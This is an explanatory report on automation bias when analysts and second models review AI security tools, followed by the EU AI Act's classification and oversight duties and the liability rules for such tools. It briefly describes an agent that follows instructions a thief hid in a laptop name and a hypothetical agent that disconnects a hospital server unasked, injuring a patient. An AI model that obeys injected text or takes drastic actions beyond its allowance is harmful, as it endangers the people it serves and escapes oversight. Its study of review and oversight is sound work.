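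When people received explanations and were also told the right answers, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (g = 0.3), although the estimate is uncertain. When people received explanations but not the answers, the combination did clearly worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31). None of the experiments deliberately varied whether people received this feedback, so some other difference between them could explain the result. If feedback is the cause, SOCs have a problem, because an analyst who wrongly closes an alert may never find out.

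The average results also provide little evidence about how people perform on novel cases, which are the main reason for keeping a person involved. *Confirmation bias* cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2021) in which people working with the AI didn't outperform the AI alone, even on cases unlike its training data. A SOC analyst might still add something, since she can phone the employee or ask the IT team about a planned change. But the experiment is a reason not to assume that people will notice when a case is unfamiliar to the tool.

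### When the tool and the reviewer miss the same attacks

If a tool misses 10% of attacks and a reviewer misses 10%, it is tempting to multiply the two and expect only 1% to get past both. That is correct only if their misses are unrelated. Ghanem uses a formula from research on software reliability to account for the relationship. Adapted to a tool and its reviewer, it is:

P(both miss) = P(tool misses) × P(reviewer misses) + covariance

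The covariance is positive if the two tend to miss the same attacks, negative if each tends to catch what the other misses, and zero if their misses are unrelated.

Suppose that a tenth of attacks are hard to recognise, perhaps because the attacker does little that looks unusual. The tool and the reviewer each miss 82% of the hard attacks and 2% of the rest. Each therefore misses 0.1 × 82% + 0.9 × 2% = 10% of attacks overall. If they work separately, the share that both miss is:

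0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 0.0676, or about 6.8%

The product of their overall miss rates is 1%, so the covariance contributes the other 5.8 percentage points. A SOC that tested this reviewer on a typical mix of attacks would find that she catches 90%, but she would catch only about a third of the attacks the tool misses, because most of those are hard for her too.

In this example, neither knows what the other decided. If the reviewer sees the tool's verdict first, her misses can follow the tool's even when all attacks are equally hard. Bono's experiment allows a rough estimate of this effect, because he chose which attacks the agent would miss without regard to how hard they were. One in five of the attacks in each analyst's queue had a false verdict, so the agent's miss rate was effectively 20%. The bottom three rows below are calculated from his results:

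| | Analysts who saw no verdicts | Analysts who saw the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of attacks the agent flagged | 18% | 12% |
| Missed, of attacks the agent cleared | 17% | 46% |
| Missed, of all attacks | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Missed by both analyst and agent | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Expected if their misses were unrelated | 3.6% | 3.8% |

The verdicts hardly changed the analysts' overall miss rate, but they nearly tripled the share of attacks that both the analyst and the agent missed. A SOC that tracked only its analysts' overall miss rate would not notice the increase. The small gain on flagged attacks could be due to chance, and the order of the emails may account for some of the rest.

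These joint figures apply to a SOC that acts when either the tool or the analyst recognises an attack. If the analyst makes the final decision, the SOC misses every attack she fails to recognise, including any that the tool caught.

Ghanem proposes measuring the overlap by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on attacks the tool missed by her miss rate on attacks chosen independently of the tool. A ratio of 1 means that the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the tool's, and in the example with hard attacks the ratio is about 6.8. To estimate it, a SOC could mix attacks its tool missed with other staged attacks and send both to analysts as ordinary alerts. This would require a fair number of known misses, which may take years to collect.

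### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The most direct remedy is to have the analyst record her own judgement before she sees the tool's. Ghanem cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of design reduced over-reliance on AI. Bono's control group suggests the possible benefit: analysts who saw no verdict missed 17% of attacks instead of 46%, though they also raised more false alarms. Ghanem lists the effect of this order on attacks that both analyst and tool miss as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

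This approach also loses most of the time the tool was supposed to save, because the analyst has to investigate from the beginning. It therefore suits the random sample of closed alerts better than the whole queue. The SOC would have to mix the sample with alerts the tool did not close, because an analyst who knows that every alert was closed already knows the tool's verdict.

Planted test cases address several problems. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes injecting synthetic attacks into a SOC to measure how well its analysts identify and investigate them. If an analyst who checks 20 closed alerts a day also receives one planted attack, about 1 in 21 of the alerts she sees deserves escalation, instead of 1 in 10,000. She can also learn the right answer soon afterwards, which Berger and colleagues associate with better teamwork. According to Ghanem, Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that experts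 regained vigilance when the automation's reliability varied.

The evidence that planted cases reduce inattention is indirect, however, because *SAIBERSOC* is a method for measurement, not for reducing inattention. Planted attacks also have to look real. If they all come from the same test machine, analysts will soon learn to recognise it. Someone also has to know which attacks are planted, so that nobody shuts down a real server in response to one.

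Direct evidence that workload limits reduce automation bias is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, but there were few cases, and it may have made the errors more serious. The stronger argument for limits is that reviewers need enough time to check each action. An analyst who approves 400 actions in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, which isn't long enough to search the logs or phone anyone. Ghanem recommends comparing the time reviewers take with the time the decision needs, and how often they overrule the tool with how often it is wrong. An analyst who has never overruled a tool that is wrong 5% of the time isn't reviewing its work.

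Ghanem recommends that analysts regularly practice without the tool to maintain their skills, with planted attacks to measure each analyst's unaided performance. He bases this on Bainbridge's argument, not on a trial. In Bono's experiment, the least experienced analysts caught 8 to 9 percentage points more attacks than others. He thinks this is because junior staff sort phishing emails every day. Recent practice may matter more than seniority for a task like this, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

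Explanations are a popular remedy but have weaker support. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from them in 2024. In their 2026 analysis, AI improved people's performance over working alone by more when it gave explanations, but that doesn't show that explanations helped people catch its errors. A false explanation can also be as fluent as a true one, as in Bono's planted cases. Warnings about automation bias are no more dependable. The EU AI Act expects people who oversee high-risk systems to be aware of this bias, but if it resists training, awareness probably won't be enough.

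### Machines as reviewers

A second language model could review every alert that the first one closes, which no team of analysts could do. It would not get tired, but it can make the same mistakes as the first model or approve the first model's mistakes.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that language models have a weakness much like automation bias. They asked models to look for flaws in C and C++ functions and gave them notes from an analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes wrongly listed a missing safety check as present, and others wrongly listed an existing check as missing.

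False assurances lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same code. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check that was said to be missing and find it. Bono's analysts showed the same difference. A likely explanation is that an assurance gives reviewers a reason to stop looking, whereas an alarm gives them something specific to look for.

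Telling the models to treat assurances as unproven claims worked at first but failed on new examples. Checking each note in a separate step and then showing the model which notes were false worked better. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes contained false assurances, but the gain for a second model was half as large and could have been due to chance. A machine reviewer should therefore check the evidence directly rather than comment on the first model's report. The poor results of self-review in ALERT-BENCH also suggest this.

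Using a model from another company helps less than one might expect, because companies train their models on much of the same public text and code. Ghanem cites Nogueira and colleagues, who combined programs written by five language models and let them vote on each answer. Voting improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs' errors had been unrelated. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. These results don't come from security alerts, but they suggest that agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were unrelated.

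A second detector is more likely to catch what the first one misses if it works differently. An anomaly detector, for example, would probably catch the 20 MB payroll download. But two detectors that read the same logs will both fail if the attacker switches off logging.

Within narrow limits, a fixed rule can be the most independent form of review. Suppose a SOC requires an analyst to check every new setting that forwards a finance employee's mail outside the company. The requirement applies at any hour, however persuasive the agent's explanation is. But it doesn't catch a thief who downloads the mail instead of forwarding it.

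The table compares the four kinds of reviewer. The ratings are a matter of judgement, not measured results.

| Reviewer | Likely to share the tool's misses? | Can find facts that aren't in the logs? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Yes, if she sees the verdict first, and on hard cases | Yes | Limited time and attention |
| Second language model | Often | Only through systems it can reach | Accepts false assurances |
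| Different kind of detector | Less often | No | Adds its own false alarms |
| Fixed rule | Rarely, for the cases it covers | No | Covers only what someone foresaw |

For routine closures, a combination of machine reviewers is probably better than a person who approves each one after reading the agent's verdict. The machines can examine every alert and cost little. People are more useful where they can find out something that the tools can't, such as whether a colleague expected a change to a server. Research on a similar kind of checking gives another reason not to leave everything to the AI. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) tested teams that assessed whether social science research could be reproduced. People with AI help did better than teams led by AI, but no better than people without it.

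### What Ghanem leaves to people

Ghanem accepts that machines can do much of the checking, but argues that three responsibilities remain with people: deciding what a system is supposed to do, answering for its results, and having the final authority to stop it. None of these requires a person to approve individual actions.

The first applies to a SOC whenever the right answer depends on what the organisation wants. A tool can establish that an employee copied 20 MB of payroll files to a personal laptop, but company policy determines whether that is allowed. Ghanem argues that any automatic check, even a mathematical proof, can show only whether a system meets a stated requirement, not whether the requirement is right.

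The people entitled to decide may still decide badly. Managers may leave the policy vague or approve limits they don't understand. Ghanem acknowledges that the owner of a requirement can be wrong.

The other two responsibilities are also less distinctively human than they sound. Ghanem concedes that an independent automatic monitor could trigger the halt, as long as a person decides when it should and answers for that decision. He also concedes that people are accountable because current laws and institutions make them so, and that a country could choose differently. So this part of his argument depends more on current arrangements than on anything people do better than machines.

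Ghanem claims that people's mistakes probably differ more from a model's than another model's mistakes do. Part of his evidence is that altered inputs that reliably fool trained classifiers affect people much less. That may not hold for security alerts, where an attacker can make a theft look ordinary to people and models alike. Ghanem himself says that whether a particular person's mistakes are independent of a particular machine's has to be measured.

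Ghanem's proposal is also in tension with Bainbridge's argument. If machines handle routine alerts and people only set limits, check samples and stop the system in an emergency, those people will have little daily experience of attacks. They may then set poor limits or hesitate to stop the tool. Ghanem's remedy is regular practice, so his scheme relies heavily on a measure he supports with argument but not a trial.

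## What the EU AI Act requires, and which security tools it covers

Ghanem concedes that people are accountable for AI systems partly because laws require it. One such law, the EU AI Act, requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, meaning those in the categories that carry the Act's strictest duties short of a ban. Most AI security tools that sort alerts or monitor networks are not in these categories.

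The Act divides its duties between providers, who develop an AI system and market it or put it into service, and deployers, who use it under their own authority. If a tool closes the alert about the 3 a.m. login, the company that sold the tool is the provider and the finance employee's employer is the deployer. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the rules also apply to providers outside the EU that sell their systems in the EU.

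### Why most security tools are not high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and policing. Annex I lists EU laws on the safety of products such as lifts and medical devices, and some AI components of those products are high-risk too. Neither annex lists the detection of cyberattacks.

The closest entry in Annex III is critical infrastructure, which covers safety components used in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, a paragraph of the Act's preamble reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, describes safety components as those that directly protect people, property or the physical structure of the infrastructure, such as a water-pressure monitor or a fire alarm in a cloud computing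 centre. Under the recital, components meant solely for cybersecurity should not qualify.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page applies this to a tool that monitors a power grid's communication networks for unusual traffic and alerts security staff to possible intrusions. The tool works independently of the systems that physically control the grid, and the Commission places it outside the high-risk category.

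A missed attack on a power grid could still cause a blackout. The recital seems to distinguish equipment that protects people directly, such as a fire alarm, from software whose failure would hurt them only if an attacker exploited it.

Some security software isn't AI under the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeat the legal definition, under which an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Trained classifiers, anomaly detectors and language-model agents do this, but fixed rules and playbooks probably don't.

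### How a security product can become high-risk

Employee monitoring is probably the most common way for a security tool to fall under Annex III, which includes AI that a provider intends for monitoring and evaluating the performance and behaviour of people at work. Many security tools monitor employees' accounts, but a tool meant to detect stolen passwords has a different purpose from one meant to detect disloyal staff. Recital 55 does not exempt the second tool, because it concerns only infrastructure.

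Article 6(3) exempts some systems with a listed use if they pose no significant risk, for example because they do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, that is, automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their behaviour or reliability. Scoring each employee on how likely they are to steal data is almost certainly profiling. A detector that compares each login with the employee's usual habits is a less clear case. Its provider can argue that the detector evaluates the login and not the employee, but that argument fails if the sales material promises to expose untrustworthy staff.

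Annex III also lists several uses by the police or on their behalf, such as judging the reliability of evidence and profiling people during a criminal investigation. A contractor that profiles hacking suspects for the police would be using a high-risk system. A company that only hands over its logs after a theft probably isn't acting on behalf of the police. A police force that protects its own network with an ordinary detector isn't using it for any of the listed purposes.

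Tools that guard buildings and equipment can be high-risk, even though network monitors aren't. The European Commission gives the example of cameras, radar and drone controls that protect the perimeter of electricity infrastructure. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, these tools are high-risk only if the authorities have designated the operator as a "critical entity" under a separate EU law. The operator doesn't have to tell the vendor about its designation and can instead require a compliant product in its purchasing documents.

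SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* lists identifying people by their typing patterns, without their active participation, as high-risk. But the Act excludes from this category checks that someone is who she claims to be, and recital 54 excludes biometric systems meant solely for cybersecurity. A tool that checks whether the person using the finance employee's account types like her should therefore fall outside this category.

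The last route is through regulated products. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by a law in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and that law must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks the product before sale. The European Commission says in its draft that a cybersecurity component can be a safety component here if its failure could endanger people or property. It reads recital 55's exclusion as applying only to critical infrastructure.

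A hospital infusion pump might receive instructions over a network and use AI to block malicious ones. The pump could give a patient too much of a drug if the AI let through a false instruction or blocked a nurse's genuine instruction to stop. EU law generally requires an outside assessment of such pumps, so the AI would probably be high-risk.

Radio equipment, such as a Wi-Fi router, is now much less likely to qualify. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, an outside assessment no longer counts if a product needs it only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. The Commission's draft notes that makers of radio equipment can assess its safety themselves. Together, these rules seem to exclude most security features in routers, though neither document says so directly.

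The amendment similarly leaves most duties for AI in machines to the EU's machinery law, and the Commission must add matching requirements to that law by 2 August 2028.

### Four products, step by step

To classify a product, a provider has to ask what it intends the product to do, whether Annex III lists that use, whether Article 6(3) exempts it, and whether the product is part of something that Annex I covers. Here are the likely answers for four invented products:

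| Product | Use listed in Annex III? | Safety component of a product that needs outside assessment for safety? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that closes or escalates alerts | No | No | No |
| The same agent, with a weekly trustworthiness score for each employee | Yes, employment | No | Yes |
| Platform that monitors a water company's network and runs the cameras around its reservoirs | Probably, because of the cameras | No | Probably |
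| Office router that uses AI to block malicious traffic | No | No | No |

The first agent stays outside the category even if nobody reviews the alerts it closes. AI is poorly suited to closing alerts, but the Act classifies systems by intended use rather than failure rate.

The weekly score brings the second agent into the employment category, and the exemption in Article 6(3) doesn't apply because the score is profiling. The provider might prohibit customers from using the score to evaluate staff in its terms of service, but the European Commission says this isn't enough if the product's examples or marketing promote that use.

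The water company's platform no longer serves cybersecurity alone. If the company is a designated critical entity, the cameras probably count as safety components, by analogy with the Commission's electricity example. Whether the network monitor is then also high-risk depends on how closely the two work together. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), another summary of the draft, explains that the Commission would assess linked systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision. A provider could reduce the uncertainty by selling the monitor as a separate product with no part in the cameras' decisions.

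The router meets neither condition for regulated products. If it missed an attack, the office could lose data or money, but the European Commission doesn't count purely financial loss as endangering health, safety or property. The conclusion would be different for the same software inside the infusion pump.

### A tool that can shut down industrial controls

Suppose a detector monitors the network of a power company that is a designated critical entity. If its output indicates that an attacker has reached the controllers in a substation, it can shut them down. None of the Commission's examples describes a tool like this, so its status under the Act has to be inferred.

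The provider could rely on recital 55, since the tool's only purpose is to stop cyberattacks. But the grid monitor in the European Commission's example only sends alerts and is independent of the physical controls. The Commission also excludes a system that warns of coming power cuts, partly because it doesn't act by itself and a false warning wouldn't cause a power cut, whereas a false alarm from the detector in the substation could.

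The Act's articles also point towards high-risk status. Under the amended definition, a safety component can be any component whose failure endangers people or property, with no exception for cybersecurity. A new paragraph in Article 6 adds that AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety qualify as safety components. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but don't let them override the articles. The provider could reply that the new paragraph only limits the exclusion just before it, which covers functions such as convenience and performance, and does not affect recital 55.

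The tool is probably high-risk. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question, so a cautious provider would either meet the high-risk requirements or remove the shutdown function.

The answer would change if the provider sold the same tool to a hospital or a chemical plant, because Annex III doesn't count either as critical infrastructure, even though a wrongful shutdown there could also injure people. The tool could still qualify as a safety component of a regulated product, but not merely because the site is dangerous.

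Requiring an analyst to approve each shutdown wouldn't remove the tool from the high-risk category. The reason given in the draft guidelines, according to Mondaq, is that human involvement can't change the purpose or area for which a provider intends a system. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

The Commission's examples make this principle harder to apply. The Commission includes a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about matters such as shutdown procedures, but excludes one that detects them so that a human operator can check them. It may mean that the first system serves a critical function and the second only adds background information, but the descriptions overlap so much that a provider could plausibly apply either to the same system.

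### Records, instructions and accuracy

Articles 12 to 15 set design requirements that providers of high-risk systems must meet. In the examples that follow, the tool is the agent that scores employees, and it also suspends an employee's access if her score passes a threshold.

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that people can trace risks and monitor how it works. For an agent, a useful record would include each search, its result, the score and any action. Article 26 requires the deployer to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. That may be too short for security work, since breaches took an average of about six months and three weeks to discover, according to the IBM report that Mohsin and colleagues cite.

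Article 13 requires instructions that help the deployer interpret the system's output. They must include the system's accuracy, the circumstances in which it may create risks, and the measures for human oversight. The instructions could help with novel cases if the provider discloses, for example, that it never tested the agent on staff who travel. But the Act doesn't specify a measure of accuracy, so a provider could quote overall accuracy, which is misleading when few employees steal data.

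Article 15 requires accuracy appropriate to the system's purpose but sets no minimum figure. The system must also withstand faults and deliberate manipulation, including altered inputs and corrupted training data. If it keeps learning after sale, the provider must limit the risk that the system's biased outputs become its training data. Barbero and colleagues found a similar problem when their malware detector learned from its own verdicts.

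### What Article 14 asks of an analyst's screen, authority and time

Article 14 requires the provider to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It lists five things those people must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. It doesn't generally require them to approve each action, so it can be enough for a person to monitor the system and intervene when necessary. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

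The person overseeing the system must understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results. An analyst who sees only a list of scores can't do this. Her screen would also have to show when a log source has failed, or when the agent suddenly flags twice as many people as usual. She needs access to the provider's test results and permission to report faults outside her team. She also needs work time away from the queue, because a gradual change won't be visible in any single case.

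She must also remain aware of automation bias, which is probably the weakest of the five requirements. An on-screen warning might satisfy the wording, but hiding the agent's score until she has recorded her own view would be more useful. Her employer would then have to accept that she will sometimes disagree with the tool.

Article 14 also requires that she be able to interpret the output correctly. The screen should show whether the agent's scores are calibrated or only rank employees. It should also list the searches that found nothing, so she can judge how much weight to give those results. If the evidence is still ambiguous, she needs permission to contact the employee or her manager, and enough time to wait for an answer.

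The fourth ability is to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This depends mainly on authority. If an analyst needs a director's approval to restore an employee's access, and the director is asleep, the analyst can't reverse the suspension in practice. The screen needs a control that restores access, and the tool must not take steps that nobody can undo, such as deleting the employee's files. The analyst must also be able to override a decision before it does harm, which may require a delay before the suspension takes effect.

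Finally, she must be able to intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. For the scoring agent, a safe state might mean that it suspends no one else and passes its scores to a person. For a tool that controls a substation, switching everything off could be the most dangerous choice, so engineers have to decide in advance what the tool leaves running. The analyst on duty must be allowed to press the button without asking first, and the tool must stop quickly enough to limit harm.

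Neither Article 14 nor the main oversight duty for deployers, in Article 26, mentions time. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" and Article 14's "effectively" can reasonably be read as including enough time, but a deployer that gives a reviewer 72 seconds per case doesn't break any stated limit.

### Who takes on these duties

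The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it appears to create a serious enough risk. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, so a company could not lawfully introduce the scoring agent in secret.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system so that it becomes high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) notes that a deployer can become a provider by building an agent for a high-risk purpose, such as managing employees' performance. A SOC that gives a general-purpose language model access to staff logs and asks it to rank employees by trustworthiness could therefore take on all the provider's duties, including the technical documentation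 and the conformity assessment.

The original provider then has to help. The European Union's amendment specifies that the provider must share documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating in advance that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Many security vendors will probably do so, and a SOC that ignores the restriction would then not get their help.

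Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately.

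A missed attack can be a serious incident if a high-risk system's failure contributed to one of these results. Wrongly suspending an employee for an afternoon usually wouldn't be one, unless the system had, for example, discriminated unlawfully. Under the amendment, a company that developed both the agent and the language model inside it generally reports to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority, except for systems in critical infrastructure and regulated products.

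### Duties that apply to other security tools

A few parts of the Act apply to security tools outside the high-risk category. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support this understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. A suitable measure for a SOC might be to train staff on the kinds of attack its tool has missed.

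Article 50 requires providers to make sure that AI systems that deal directly with people disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious. If an agent messages the finance employee to ask whether the 3 a.m. login was hers, the message should tell her that it comes from an AI. Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a form that computers can detect, with some exceptions. The EU gave them until 2 December 2026 to do this for systems on the market before August.

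The Act also bans some practices, whether or not the system is otherwise high-risk. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer from employees' faces or voices whether they are angry, except for medical or safety reasons.

Articles 12 to 15, 26 and 73 do not apply to an ordinary alert-sorting agent. Its provider can follow them voluntarily, and a customer can require some of them by contract. EU security laws and the risk of liability may also give both companies reasons to keep records and supervise the tool.

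### Dates, guidelines and standards

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for regulated products. The amendment, which appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Of the invented products, the agent that scores employees would fall under the 2027 date and the infusion pump under the 2028 date.

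According to the European Union, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Security vendors regularly retrain detectors and replace the language models inside agents, but it is unclear whether either would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

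The Commission's examples come from guidelines that still appear to be a draft. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), it extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The final version won't be binding either. The draft predates the amended definition of a safety component, so the examples about infrastructure and regulated products could change.

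Technical standards are further behind. The EU has asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards for high-risk systems. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026.

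The standard on human oversight, logging and transparency, prEN 18229-1, wasn't among the three drafts that Data Protection Report listed as open for public comment in May. In October, the European Parliament described every standard except the one on quality management as still under development. Providers therefore have no agreed test of whether an analyst can, for example, understand a score or stop a tool in time, and each has to design its own.

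## Who answers when an AI security tool is wrong

The AI Act's high-risk duties don't cover most AI security tools, so who answers for a tool's mistake depends mostly on other laws, contracts and employers. The customer usually answers to the authorities and the public, the vendor pays little, and the analyst on duty is the easiest person to blame.

### Four meanings of accountability

Being "accountable" can mean at least four things, which are having to explain a decision, facing discipline for it, paying for the harm, and answering to a regulator. These often fall on different parties. A vendor may be the only one who can explain why its model closed an alert, even though its contract frees it from paying for the harm. An analyst can lose her job over a mistake even if no court would make her pay for it.

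The duties can also conflict. After the July 2024 outage, CrowdStrike's president said publicly that the company had done something "horribly wrong". According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, a Georgia judge cited that statement when she let Delta Air Lines sue the company for gross negligence, carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake. A company that expects lawsuits therefore has a reason to explain less.

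Two invented cases show how the duties are divided. In the first, a food wholesaler in the EU with 2,000 staff pays a managed-service firm to monitor its systems, and the firm uses a vendor's AI agent. The agent investigates the 3 a.m. login, finds no other alerts from the same address and proposes to close the alert as business travel. The firm's night analyst has 400 closures to approve in her shift and approves this one after 50 seconds. The thief copies the payroll files, and nobody notices for six weeks.

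In the second case, a similar agent monitors a hospital's network. A software update makes a server that holds medication orders send far more data than usual, and the agent disconnects it without asking anyone. Staff need fifty minutes to reconnect it, and in that time a patient gets a second dose of a blood thinner and suffers serious bleeding.

No single party can fully explain either mistake. The vendor knows how the agent works, but only the managed-service firm knows why one analyst had 400 closures to approve, and only the hospital knows why the agent was allowed to disconnect a server that nurses depended on.

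Whether to discipline anyone is up to each employer. Disciplining the analyst would be hard to justify unless she ignored something she had the time and training to check. The hospital's analyst had no decision to make. The two security chiefs bear more responsibility because they chose or accepted the agents' limits.

### Reporting to the authorities

Four EU laws can require a report after a mistake like these, and each has its own deadlines:

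| Law | Who reports | What they report | First deadline | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | Significant incidents | 24 hours | 72 hours, then a final report within a month |
| DORA | Banks and other financial firms | Major IT incidents | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after learning of it | 72 hours after the first report, then a final report within a month |
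| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | 24 hours | 72 hours, then a final report |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The organisation that decides how personal data is used | Data breaches, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | Missing details as they emerge |

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers managed security firms as well as sectors such as health, energy and food. Article 20 requires an organisation's management body, usually its board, to approve its security measures, oversee them and take training. Members of that body can be liable if the organisation breaks its security duties. If the organisation is in the directive's stricter category, which includes large hospitals, authorities can seek a temporary ban on its chief executive as a last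 resort.

NIS2 doesn't specify how much freedom a board may give an AI agent. But a board that approved "automatic response" without asking which machines the agent could disconnect would struggle to show that it had overseen the agent. The exact duties also depend on the national laws that implement the directive. These were due by October 2024, but many were late, and Germany's took effect in December 2025.

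The hospital probably has to report its own tool's mistake. Under NIS2, any event that compromises the availability of data or services is an incident, whether or not an attacker caused it. The hospital must state in its first report whether it suspects a malicious act. In its final report it must give the likely cause, which requires knowing why the agent acted.

In the payroll case, the deadlines run from when the wholesaler becomes aware of the theft, six weeks after the analyst approved the closure. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says an organisation is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that someone has compromised personal data. The position is less clear if the agent found the thief's mail-forwarding rule on the first night and dismissed it. The wholesaler could argue that no person knew. A regulator could reply that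 the wholesaler had the evidence and chose a tool that dismissed it, which may be a security failure even if the wholesaler reported the breach on time.

Under the GDPR, the wholesaler must also tell its employees about the theft if it puts them at high risk, as stolen bank details might. The managed-service firm handles the data on the wholesaler's behalf, so it must tell the wholesaler without undue delay, but the wholesaler must still report to the authority. The hospital may have a data breach too, because the Board's guidance treats even a temporary loss of access to critical medical data as a possible risk to patients. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour limit to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches.

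If the wholesaler were a bank, DORA would replace most of the NIS2 duties. DORA has applied to financial firms since January 2025 and makes the board ultimately responsible for managing IT risk. Under Article 28, a financial firm that uses an outside IT provider remains fully responsible for its legal duties. A bank therefore can't defend itself to its regulator by blaming the vendor, although DORA requires the contract between them to oblige the vendor to help during an incident.

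The vendor's own reporting duty comes from the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act's reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of its other rules apply from December 2027. The vendor probably does not have to report an ordinary wrong verdict. But if the thief hid instructions in his laptop's name, and the agent read them in the log and followed them, then an attacker has exploited a flaw that may work against every other customer. The vendor would probably have to report it within 24 hours of finding out. It would also have to inform the affected users. If the agent runs purely as an online service, NIS2 may apply to the vendor instead.

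### Who can claim compensation

Article 82 of the GDPR lets the wholesaler's employees claim compensation for the theft of their data, including for distress. In a December 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice decided that fear of misuse can be enough for a claim. It also held that a successful attack doesn't prove security was inadequate, but that the organisation has to prove its measures were appropriate. The wholesaler would therefore have to defend its choice of an agent whose closures got less than a minute of review.

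If the managed-service firm also broke its duties under the GDPR, each employee can claim the full amount from either company, and the two companies can then divide the liability between themselves.

The injured patient has a different claim, under the new Product Liability Directive, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody proves that it was careless. The directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs online, but not free open-source software developed outside a business. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which was also the deadline for countries to adopt it. An agent that the vendor supplied in November 2026 generally remains under the 1985 directive, and lawyers long disputed whether that directive covers software.

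Only people, not companies, can claim under the new directive. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless it was used solely for professional purposes, and loss of data unless it was used for professional purposes. The patient could therefore claim from the vendor, but the hospital couldn't recover its lost income this way. The wholesaler's employees couldn't claim either, because the directive doesn't cover a breach of privacy alone.

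The patient would still have to show that the agent was defective. An agent can make a mistake without being defective, because the legal test is how much safety people are entitled to expect. Two provisions make a defect easier to prove. If the patient has a plausible case, a court can order the vendor to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the vendor does not. A court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

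Other claims depend on national law. The patient could sue the hospital for careless treatment, and perhaps the managed-service firm for setting up the agent badly, but would generally have to prove fault. The European Commission proposed a separate law in 2022 to make such claims easier when AI is involved, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### How contracts limit what vendors pay

Between businesses, the contract matters more than any of these laws. Under CrowdStrike's standard terms, for example, the customer agrees that the company doesn't guarantee to find every threat and agrees not to hold it responsible for those it misses. Neither side can claim lost profits or other indirect losses. The terms cap most other claims at the total fees for the product over the subscription.

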